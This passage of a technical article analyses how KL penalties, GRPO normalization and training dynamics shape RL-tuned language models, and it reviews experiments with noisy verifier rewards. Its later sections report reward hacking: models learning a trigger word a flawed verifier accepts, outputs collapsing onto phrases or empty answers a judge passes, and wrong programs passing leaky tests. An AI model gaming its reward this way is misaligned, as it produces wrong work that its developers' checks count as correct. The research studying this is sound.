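The exact percentages above apply to Vβ, not to GRPO. GRPO divides the reward by σ, the standard deviation of the group's verdicts, but does not divide the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is then J/σ, so the coefficient behaves like βσ/J rather than β/J.

Because σ depends on the current success rate, the weight of the penalty changes during training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this for a perfect verifier, assuming large groups, no clipping of updates and full optimization in each round. If π0 succeeds with probability p, the success rate after each round is

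1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)·exp( −1/(βσ) ) )

where σ comes from the success rate in the previous round. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) If this process converges, it ends at a fixed point, a success rate that the formula returns unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than p.

Random flips replace the 1 in the exponent with J, and σ becomes the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts. The next table compares the results for p = 0.3 and β = 0.25, with equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

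| J | Softmax optimum for Vβ | GRPO's fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 98% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 0.4% |

The reversal still happens at J = 0, but normalization makes it steeper. The fixed point also depends on which kind of error the verifier makes. At J = 0.5, it is 96% with only false negatives and nearly 100% with only false positives. It is higher with false positives because the verdicts become almost uniform as the policy improves, and dividing by their small standard deviation weakens the penalty. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite for Rad and colleagues' experiments on code, where false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, so this simple model leaves out something important.

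Normalization removes any constant added to the verdicts and any positive factor multiplying them, so it also cancels the backward correction described above. Cai and colleagues therefore apply that correction without normalization.

The theorem that the KL-regularized optimum moves smoothly doesn't apply to GRPO's fixed point. Mroueh notes that there can be several fixed points, and a small change in the verifier can determine which one training reaches. With p = 0.3 and β = 1.08, the success rate rises to nearly 100% under a perfect verifier, but only to 84% if the verifier flips one verdict in 500 at random. For Vβ, the same flips amount to a reward error with a span of 0.004, which moves the softmax optimum by less than 0.001. This β is far larger than the published coefficients, but the example shows that a KL penalty guarantees continuity only if its weight relative to the reward stays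 fixed.

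## How far the theorems reach trained networks

A training run without a KL penalty never reaches an argmax optimum, because it stops after finitely many updates. A run with a penalty can also miss the softmax optimum if the network cannot represent it or the training code optimizes a different objective.

### Stopping early acts like a KL penalty

Natural gradient ascent is the easiest method to solve exactly. It measures the size of an update by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than by how much the weights do. In its exact form, each step replaces the current policy πt with the policy π that maximizes

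η Σ π(y) r(y) − KL(π‖πt)

where η is the step size. Chen and colleagues note that this update, called mirror descent, is identical to the natural gradient for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of fixed features, if those features can represent the value of every action exactly.

Dividing by η gives the KL-regularized objective with reference πt and coefficient 1/η, so each step multiplies every response's weight by exp(η·r(y)). After T steps,

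πT(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( ηT·r(y) )

This is the softmax optimum with β = 1/(ηT), although the objective contained no penalty. A reward error of span s therefore moves the trained policy by at most tanh(ηTs/4), and the stability constant ηT/4 grows with every step. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.50 and 0.49, swapping the rewards moves the policy by 0.05 if ηT = 10 and reverses it almost completely if ηT = 1,000.

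The same method can also include a penalty. The penalty shrinks the accumulated effect of the reward by a factor of 1 − ηβ at each step, so after T steps the policy is a softmax optimum with coefficient

β / ( 1 − (1 − ηβ)^T )

For small steps, this depends only on β and ηT.

| ηT | Effective coefficient, no penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1005 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.1 |
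| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A penalty with β = 0.001 makes almost no difference until ηT approaches 1,000. In shorter runs, the stopping time provides nearly all the stability.

Pass rates give a rough estimate of ηT. If exact natural gradient training raises the pass rate on a problem from 30% to 99.9%, the log-odds of passing rise by 7.75, so ηT is 7.75 and the effective coefficient is 0.13. A run without a penalty can thus end with a policy as stable as one trained with a fairly strong penalty. This estimate is idealized because real runs use noisy gradients and share one set of weights among many problems.

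### Ordinary gradients favour the likelier of two tied responses

The natural gradient preserves the relative probabilities of tied responses, because it multiplies their weights by the same factor. Ordinary gradient ascent does not. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit θ(y) per response, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). The gradient of the expected reward is then

∂V0/∂θ(y) = π(y) ( r(y) − V0 )

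The factor π(y) makes the logits of more likely responses change faster. If A and B are both correct and A is more likely, the gap between their logits grows at the rate (π(A) − π(B))(1 − V0). The gap keeps growing until the policy never fails.

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for a wrong response. With very small steps, exp(−θ(A)) − exp(−θ(B)) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant, so we can calculate the policy's whole path.

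| Pass rate | A's share of correct responses, ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% | 67% |
| 99% | 93% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 67% |

As training continues, A's share approaches 100%, even though A and B earn the same reward. If A and B start equally likely, a tiny reward error can give one of them a lead, which then keeps growing even without the error.

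After any fixed number of exact gradient steps, the policy is still a continuous function of the reward, because each update is continuous. But the simple constant ηT/4 is specific to the natural gradient.

A KL penalty removes the dependence on the starting lead if training lasts long enough. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Mei and colleagues for policies with a separate logit for every action in every state. Without regularization, the shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t, where t is training time. With entropy regularization, the regularized objective has only one optimum, and the shortfall from it shrinks exponentially. Chen and colleagues extend the exponential rate to policies built from suitable fixed features. But they also cite a lower bound for standard softmax policy gradient whose constants depend exponentially on the number of states and the length of the task. A language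 model has a state for every possible partial response, so even guaranteed convergence could take far longer than any actual run.

### Resetting the reference divides the coefficient

The earlier R1-Zero calculation, which divided β by 26 for 26 stretches between resets of the reference policy, is one case of a general formula. If training reaches the softmax optimum in each of K stretches, and each optimum becomes the next reference, the final policy is

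πK(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( K·r(y)/β )

This is the softmax optimum for the original reference with coefficient β/K. The total variation bound becomes tanh(Ks/(4β)), and an error can now multiply a rare event's probability by as much as exp(Ks/β).

Resetting the reference also preserves the effects of old reward errors. If the reward changes between stretches, the exponent contains the sum of all the rewards used. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one response during the first five of ten stretches, and the developer then fixes the bug. After the tenth stretch, that response's odds relative to the other wrong responses are still exp(5/β) times what they were under π0. If the reference had stayed fixed, training to the optimum on the corrected reward would have removed the error's effect.

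### Clipping limits each step but not the total drift

GRPO inherits a clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. The rule compares the updated policy with the old policy that generated the current batch, rather than with π0. Let x be a response's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. Mroueh writes the response's contribution to the objective as

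A·min(x, 1 + ε) if A is positive, and A·max(x, 1 − ε) if A is negative.

With ε = 0.2, raising a good response's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, so that response's gradient is zero beyond that point. The probability can still rise further, because updates for other responses change the same weights.

Even if every ratio stays within the limit, the changes compound, because each new batch starts from the latest policy. A response whose probability rises by 20% per round becomes a million times as likely in 76 rounds. Implementations also usually clip the ratio for each token separately, as in the formula for this family of methods in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025). If each token of a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, no token comes near the limit, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely in one round.

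Clipping therefore doesn't replace the Lipschitz bound, because its limit is the same for a reward error of 0.001 as for an error of 1, whereas the Lipschitz bound shrinks in proportion to the error. Clipping also doesn't change where training can settle. When training leaves a policy unchanged, every ratio is 1 and the clip is inactive. For this reason, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) omits clipping from its analysis of GRPO's end point.

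### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The proof that the regularized optimum moves smoothly assumes that every policy is available. Suppose instead that only two are, and that π0 gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The first policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the second swaps these probabilities. Both have the same KL divergence from π0, so if A and B have equal rewards, the policies tie for every β. If one response has even a slightly higher reward, the policy that favors it is the only optimum. An arbitrarily small change in the rewards can therefore move the optimum by 0.8 in total variation, however strong the penalty is.

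The jump is possible because the set of available policies lacks some mixtures of its members. If it contained every mixture, the strong-concavity proof would still apply and give the same bound, s/(4β). The set of policies that a network can represent generally lacks some mixtures too, because averaging the probabilities of two networks usually gives a distribution that no single setting of the weights produces.

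A slightly richer example has a continuous range of policies. Responses consist of two tokens, each A or B, and π0 gives all four responses equal probability. The verifier accepts AA and BB, but the policy has to choose the two tokens independently. At β = 0.25, the unrestricted softmax optimum gives AA and BB about 49% each. An independent policy that used both tokens equally would fail half the time. Two independent policies tie for best, one giving AA about 96% and the other giving BB about 96%. Any bonus for BB, however small, makes the second the only optimum. Raising β above 0.5 removes the jump between them, but the best independent policy then chooses both tokens uniformly at random and passes only half the time.

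Dymetman argues that restrictions like this push real models towards a few responses when β is small. The objective then mostly rewards a higher pass rate, which a network can achieve by memorizing one accepted response. To do that, it only has to learn one next token at each position. To match the filtered model, it has to distribute probability correctly over all accepted responses at every branching point. Dymetman presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and illustrates it with a model small enough to calculate exactly.

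In that model, responses have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a response if its first and last tokens match. It therefore accepts 9 of the 27 possible responses, and π0 produces an accepted one about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which the last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first. Gradient ascent starts from π0 and uses exact gradients.

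| β | Most probable responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 000: 99.6% |

At small β, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although the same family contains a policy about 0.37 away. Eight random choices of π0 gave the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the trained policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, and their mean distance from the filtered model was 0.70.

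Bigram policies closer to the filtered model pass less often. The one that minimizes the KL divergence of the filtered model from the policy passes about 39% of the time. A bigram policy that always passes can use at most three of the nine accepted responses, because each middle token determines the last token and therefore the only first token that can come before that middle token. A bigram policy with a high pass rate must therefore lose some variety.

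But it doesn't explain the collapse from three responses to one. A bigram policy can give 000, 111 and 222 in the same proportions as π0. This policy always passes, and its KL divergence from π0 is smaller than that of a policy that always gives 000, so it scores higher for every positive β. Gradient ascent must have stopped short of the best bigram policy. Dymetman finds a similar problem without the restriction. The larger family contains the filtered model, but gradient ascent from π0 still collapses at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduces the collapse considerably, so the result depends on the path of training as well as the objective.

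### What GRPO converges to

GRPO's published penalty doesn't have the gradient of KL(π‖π0). For each sampled response, the penalty is

π0(y)/π(y) − 1 − log( π0(y)/π(y) )

When y is sampled from π, the average of this expression is KL(π‖π0). But the training code treats the samples as fixed when it differentiates the expression, so it ignores how changing the policy would change which responses are sampled. Vojnovic and Yun show that when the samples come from the current policy, the resulting gradient is that of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

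They then solve for the policies that training leaves unchanged. If A(y) is the average advantage of response y under such a policy, every response with a positive probability satisfies

π(y) = π0(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

The softmax optimum has an exponential in place of this fraction. The two are similar when the advantage is small compared with β, but the fraction grows without bound as the advantage approaches β, so any response the policy gives positive probability must have an advantage below β.

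With pass/fail rewards and large groups, a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − P)/P), where P is the pass rate. This advantage is below β only when P exceeds 1/(1 + β²), which is about 99.8% at β = 0.04. The threshold is the same for any nonzero pass rate of π0.

The same calculation applies to any two responses with different rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference. The policy stays at π0 if the rewards are equal, but the better response gets a probability above 1/(1 + β²) if they differ by any amount. Vojnovic and Yun's formulas therefore imply that the policy jumps at every such tie, even with a KL penalty. The table shows the better response's probability when β = 0.04 and the two responses are equally likely under π0.

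| Difference in reward | Softmax optimum | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 50.06% | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 99.96% | 98.0% |

A single update has the same problem. If 16 sampled responses all pass and one of them also receives a bonus of a billionth of a point, that response's advantage jumps from zero to about 3.9, the same value it would have if it were the only one to pass.

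Adding a small constant to the variance before dividing makes the update continuous again. Mroueh includes such a constant in the theory because without it the recursion for the pass rate is discontinuous at 0 and 1 and may have no fixed point. With the value used in the paper's plots, 0.00001, the division can still multiply a reward difference by up to 316. With an exact KL penalty at β = 0.04, a difference of 0.0001 raises the better response's probability from 50% to 69%, compared with 50.06% without normalization.

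The direction of the KL divergence also matters, even if we leave normalization out. KL(π0‖π) grows when the policy stops giving responses that are common under π0, but it hardly changes when the policy makes a rare response more likely. In the earlier example, the scorer gives a worthless one-in-a-million response a score of 1 and every other response 0.8. The optimal policy gives the worthless response a probability of 0.0007% with a penalty of 0.1·KL(π‖π0), but 50% with a penalty of 0.1·KL(π0‖π).

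The bound s/(4β) fails too. Suppose two such overrated responses each have a probability of one in a million under π0. With the second penalty, the optimum gives them 25% each. A further bonus of one millionth of a point for the first changes these to 42% and 8%. The optimum is still continuous, but its sensitivity depends on how rare the responses are under π0.

Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying each sample's penalty by π(y)/πold(y), where πold is the policy that generated the batch, restores the gradient of KL(π‖π0). The stationary policies then have the exponential form again, but dividing by the standard deviation can still leave more than one stationary policy, as in the earlier example with β = 1.08.

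Mroueh compared the theory for an exact penalty with a GRPO run that trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics at β = 0.1. The average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Under the recursion, any problem that the model initially solves 1% of the time should end up with a success rate of nearly 100%. Success rates moved towards the calculated fixed points during training, but the average gap stopped shrinking while still above zero, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The recursion treats each problem separately and assumes that the policy can become any distribution, whereas this model had to generalize to problems outside its training set.

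### The same KL coefficient can mean different penalties

GRPO's penalty is one of several ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. With ρ = π0/π for a sampled token, K1 is −log ρ, and K3, which GRPO uses, is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Training code can subtract either one from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Both estimators have the correct average, but only one of the four combinations of estimator and placement gives the correct average gradient for the divergence between complete responses.

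| Estimator | Position | Average gradient correct? | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No, it is zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The second combination applies no penalty on average. Its gradient is the gradient of log π, which averages to zero under π because probabilities always sum to one. Even setting β to 1 in this code would leave the zero-KL objective. The term still adds noise to each sampled gradient in proportion to β. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K1 in the loss, the first model became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and the second at every value except 0.1.

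When every batch came from the current policy, the combination with the correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. GRPO's normalization can't explain the difference, because these runs used a method that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Runs with K3 in the loss were also stable, so a biased gradient doesn't necessarily make a run fail, but it does mean that the theorem about the softmax optimum doesn't describe the policy the run is moving toward.

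*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) considers a third estimator, K2, which is half the square of log ρ. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct on average when samples come from the current policy. The paper proposes code that reports K3's value while using K2's gradient. This correction works for a single choice, such as one next token. When the K2 terms are summed along a response, the gradient leaves out how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. Putting K1 in the reward includes that effect.

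All of these results assume that responses are sampled from the current policy. When training reuses responses from an older policy, none of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues study has an unbiased gradient. They still found that KL regularization could stabilize training on such responses.

### An entropy bonus is a poor substitute

A developer who drops the KL penalty might reward entropy instead. An entropy bonus with weight α has the same optimum as a KL penalty with weight α and a uniform reference, so the bound on total variation is tanh(s/(4α)). But a uniform distribution over token strings puts almost all its probability on gibberish.

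Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and ten tokens are acceptable at every position. Then 10^1000 of the 10^5000 possible responses are correct, and a uniform policy passes with probability b = 10^−4000. The earlier bound on the reward lost to regularization, β log(1/b), becomes about 9,210β, while the reward for a pass is only 1. The bound in Shen's analysis of entropy-regularized training has the same term.

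The optimal policy nearly always passes when α is just below about 0.00011, but above that value it writes almost entirely random tokens, because the total entropy of the wrong responses outweighs the reward. At α = 0.0001, the stability bound is 2,500s, where s is the span of the reward error, so the bound stays below 0.1 only if s is below 0.00004. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 allows errors a thousand times as large. If π0 passes 30% of the time, the softmax optimum with that penalty passes 99.99% of the time.

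Training that starts from a capable model and stops early won't reach the random-token optimum, but an entropy bonus still pulls the policy toward it. Shen found that an ordinary entropy bonus added little to GRPO on mathematics problems. In one run with a fixed bonus weight, entropy was steady at first and then fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance levelled off. In Shen's synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

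Shen's alternative calculates entropy only over the tokens to which the current policy assigns the highest probability, and adjusts the entropy coefficient during training. It avoids rewarding most of the gibberish and outperformed the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks. But its token set changes with the policy, and the Lipschitz bound requires a fixed reference and a fixed coefficient, so the bound doesn't apply to this method.

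## Experiments that train on deliberately wrong rewards

A direct test of continuity would be to train the same model on two slightly different rewards and measure how much the trained policies differ. Most experiments with wrong rewards are instead designed to measure how much error training can tolerate, so they compare a clean reward with a badly damaged one. Rad and colleagues come closest to a direct test, lowering the verifier's Youden index, J, in steps past zero, the point where the unregularized optimum reverses.

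### An equation for training without a penalty

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the average course of GRPO on one problem when the steps are very small. Let P be the success rate, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. Then

rate of change of P = η C (J/σ) P²(1 − P)²

The ratio J/σ is the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses. One factor of P(1 − P) comes from the ordinary gradient, which changes a response's logit in proportion to its probability. The other comes from converting logits into probabilities. C, which is at most 2, measures how concentrated the policy is within the correct responses and within the wrong ones.

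The sign of J alone determines whether P eventually converges to 1 or to 0, so this limit jumps at J = 0. But after any fixed amount of training, P is a continuous function of J.

### Adding a KL penalty to the equation

Rad and colleagues model the penalty as a second term that pulls the success rate back towards P0, the success rate of π0:

rate of change of P = η C (J/σ) P²(1 − P)² − β P(1 − P) [ ℓ(P) − ℓ(P0) ]

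Here ℓ(P) = log(P/(1 − P)) is the log-odds of success. Training settles where the two terms cancel:

β [ ℓ(P) − ℓ(P0) ] = η C (J/σ) P(1 − P)

The balance point is P0 when J = 0, and it rises gradually as J goes from negative to positive. Near J = 0, the penalty therefore replaces a jump from 0% to 100% with a smooth change, as it does for the softmax optimum.

Rad and colleagues also state that the balance point is unique for every β above zero, but their proof doesn't establish this. It relies on the left side rising from minus infinity to plus infinity while the right side stays bounded. That guarantees that the two sides cross at least once, but the right side first rises and then falls as P increases, so they can cross three times.

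Suppose both flip rates are 45%, so J = 0.1, and let P0 = 1.1%, ηC = 1 and β = 0.01. The terms then cancel at success rates of about 1.5%, 18% and 59%. Training moves away from the middle one and can settle at either of the others. If it starts from π0, it stops at 1.5%. At J = 0.17 it stops at about 3%, but at J = 0.18 the two lower balance points no longer exist, and the success rate climbs to about 80%. In this equation, a small change in J can therefore make the final success rate jump, even with a KL penalty.

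This jump comes from combining two kinds of gradient. Rad and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for the reward and the natural gradient for the penalty, so only the reward term has the second factor of P(1 − P). If both terms came from the gradient of one objective, they would share the same factors, and the balance would be

β [ ℓ(P) − ℓ(P0) ] = J/σ

This is the fixed point for GRPO with random flips from the section on wrong verdicts. With the numbers above, it gives a success rate of nearly 100% at J = 0.1. (It can also have several solutions, but only if σ changes enough with P, which it hardly does when the flip rates are this high.)

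The extra factor also exaggerates how well a weak penalty protects against a misleading verifier. Rad and colleagues conclude that even an infinitesimal β prevents total collapse when J is negative. Suppose both flip rates are 75%, so J = −0.5, and π0 succeeds half the time. With ηC = 1 and β = 0.01, their equation settles at a success rate of about 3%. The version with matching gradients settles at about 10^−50, which is above zero but in practice a collapse.

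The penalty in this equation acts only on the total probability of correct responses, so it does not stop GRPO from concentrating on whichever correct response was most likely at the start. Rad and colleagues derive a second version for the full KL divergence, which also counts drift among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. In that version, losing variety lowers accuracy. If π0 succeeds half the time and the policy has concentrated on one response that made up 10% of π0's correct ones, the penalty pulls the success rate towards 9% instead of 50%.

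### Random flips on programming problems

To test the equation without a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each problem's test-suite result as the truth and flipped it at random, independently for each response. They used GRPO with 8 responses per problem, probability ratios clipped at 0.2, and a KL coefficient of zero in every run. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, and evaluated the trained models on 594 other problems, of which the model solved about 12.8% before training.

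The last column below is a rough check on the equation. Its values are calculated by assuming that every problem starts at 12.8% and choosing the amount of training that makes the result for a perfect verifier match the measured one.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Measured pass rate | Pass rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 20.8% (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
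| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | 12.4% |

The equation matches the results reasonably well when J is positive, including the gap between the two verifiers with J = 0.3. At a success rate of 12.8%, verdicts vary much less when the verifier's errors are false negatives, because it rejects nearly everything. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, so learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with this verifier. Rad and colleagues instead connect the gap to the last stage of training, where the failure rate shrinks like 1/t² without false negatives and like 1/t with them. However, that effect would favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse.

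The run at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. The model got worse, as expected, but the reward term is at most about a tenth as strong as with a perfect verifier, so the model should have lost less than half a percentage point. Instead, it lost nearly everything. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, so that more of them hit the length limit and receive a reward of zero, which adds systematic false negatives and lowers J further. Something like this probably contributed, but with only one setting below zero, it is hard to tell how the collapse depends on J.

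These results fit a reversal at J = 0, but they don't show a discontinuity. Moving from J = 0 to J = −0.1 raised the average reward of wrong responses by 0.1 and lowered the pass rate by 13 points. The bound for the softmax optimum allows a change that large at any β below about 0.19, so a continuous policy could have produced it. The evaluation also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This is an argmax, so a tiny shift in probabilities can change the answer.

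### Random flips with a penalty

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) study the same kind of error with a KL penalty. They prove that if J is positive but below 1, training under their model converges to a success rate higher than π0's but lower than the one reached with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues' conclusion that noise affects only the rate of learning therefore depends on having no KL penalty.

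For small coefficients, this difference is usually negligible. At J = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the balance condition implies that the odds of success grow by a factor of at least e^25, or about 70 billion. Even a problem that π0 solves once in a million attempts would then have a success rate close to 100%.

The losses in the experiments were often much larger. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping of probability ratios. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues show that clipping makes no difference to their equation when steps are small enough, so the steps in these runs were probably too large for that approximation. The KL penalty might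 have contributed to the losses, but slow learning and the missing clipping are at least as plausible as causes.

El Mansouri and colleagues also corrected the rewards for estimated flip rates. With existing reward models, this improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these models accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.59. With artificial noise and known flip rates, a corrected run of Llama-3.2-1B beat the run with clean rewards. An unbiased correction recovers the clean reward only on average, so it can't account for the additional gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the noise has a regularizing effect.

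### Flipping whole questions

Some experimenters flip the rewards of whole questions instead of single responses. Gupta and Joshi describe one such experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 50% of the questions, the model learned nothing.

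On a flipped question, the verifier accepts exactly the wrong answers, so J is −1. The unregularized optimum fails every such question and solves all the others. That optimum treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. It can learn to solve mathematics problems from the 60% of questions that weren't flipped much more easily than it can memorize which questions have reversed rewards. The results on new questions suggest that the network learned to solve the problems rather than memorize the reversals, but they don't show how it answered the flipped questions.

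Tolerance for wrong rewards varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, giving an average J of 0.4. Theories based only on the average J do not explain this.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of flip on programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, flipping the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalization probably explains the difference. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group makes them all pass, and every advantage is still zero. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts at random leaves at least one false positive in 81% of such groups. A single false positive gets an advantage of about 3.9, so a group that should have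 had no effect produces a large update in a random direction.

A model can also get worse at tasks it wasn't trained on. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on uncorrected noisy rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. None of the bounds on intended reward covers such a loss, because the training reward doesn't measure it.

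### False positives that the policy can trigger

Across the 58 studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the pattern of a verifier's errors affects training more than their frequency does. Random flips in its verdicts usually just delay learning. Training suffers most when the verifier accepts wrong responses because of a feature the policy can learn to produce.

Egashira and colleagues trained models on artificial arithmetic tasks with a verifier that also accepted any response with a chosen feature, the trigger. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when it was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a loss. Across their experiments, the loss depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by the average advantage it brought.

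If the trigger always works, a wrong answer that uses it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. But the model trained on clean rewards was right 85.6% of the time, so trying to answer correctly earned about 0.856 on average. Using the trigger was therefore strictly better among the policies this network could learn. If the trigger works only half the time, a wrong answer that uses it earns 0.5 on average, which is worse than trying to answer correctly.

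The same comparison roughly shows what a KL penalty could do. Suppose π0 writes the trigger in 1% of its responses. A policy that always writes it can then have a KL divergence from π0 of log 100, or about 4.6, and a score of 1 − 4.6β. The honest policy scores at most 0.856, so always writing the trigger scores higher for any β below about 0.03.

The collapse to 0.6% isn't evidence of discontinuity, because the reward error has a span of 1 and the general bound allows almost any change from an error that large at the usual values of β. The half-working trigger shows that the size of the error matters, since halving the average bonus was enough to prevent the collapse.

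Models also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues did 10 runs on mathematics problems that differed only in their random seeds, and 5 collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that the judge accepted. An experimenter who trained one model on each of two slightly different rewards could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the reward.

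### Leaky tests that ship with a benchmark

The false positives in Zhang's experiment arose naturally, because MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other. Both sets used five seeds, 400 steps, groups of 8 and no KL penalty.

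Runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored by the additional tests, they were 0.20 points behind (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that any deficit below 1.5 points was acceptable.

Without a penalty, the objective does not limit the share of false positives when correct programs pass too. In these runs, the share rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow when training continued to twice as many steps. Zhang's check of 16 programs per task before training also showed where the false positives would occur, with a correlation of 0.80 with their later frequency.

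Equal rewards explain this well. A correct program and a false positive in the same group receive the same advantage, so GRPO favors neither. The wrong programs that passed were mostly of kinds the untrained model already wrote. Training preserved roughly the mixture that the filtered model would have, although the objective didn't require it.

The false positives had some opportunity to grow. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. On the 47 new tasks where the untrained model had produced false positives, runs with the original tests did 1.6 points worse, but Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the pattern didn't replicate cleanly in two other model families.

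Some of the apparent false positives were also harmless. Zhang examined all 2,821 from the first model and classified 47.6% as genuinely wrong programs. The rest mostly failed because of faults in the additional tests, such as invalid inputs or a conflicting output convention.

The runs also hadn't gone far, with both sets improving by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so early stopping may explain most of the stability. The experiment is good evidence that a leaky verifier can be harmless in a short run without a penalty. The result could be different in a longer run, or if a small extra reward happened to favour the wrong programs.

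### A slight change to one reward model

Xu reports the experiment that looks most like a direct test of continuity. Xu trained two copies of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on the same safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each type. For one copy, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model. The two copies performed quite differently on several safety and human-values benchmarks. A third copy, trained without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed considerably from the first.

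Xu takes these results as strong evidence that the policy is brittle. The results show that a modest-looking intervention can matter, but they can't distinguish a discontinuity from a steep continuous response. Xu doesn't give the size of the reward change, so it can't be compared with the change in the policy. The comparison also has only one run per condition, and in Li and colleagues' experiment the random seed alone determined whether a model collapsed. Removing prompts changes the training data rather than the reward for a given response, so the third copy doesn't test the effect of a reward change.

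Xu used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The softmax optimum is continuous at that value, but a reward error with a span of 0.01 can still move it by up to 0.99 in total variation, so even a precise measurement would have been ambiguous.

A better experiment would make the same change to the reward at several sizes, for example 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with many seeds at each. If the policy varies continuously with the reward, the difference between the average results should shrink towards zero as the change does. If the difference stays large even at the smallest size, a jump is plausible, though no finite set of runs can prove one.

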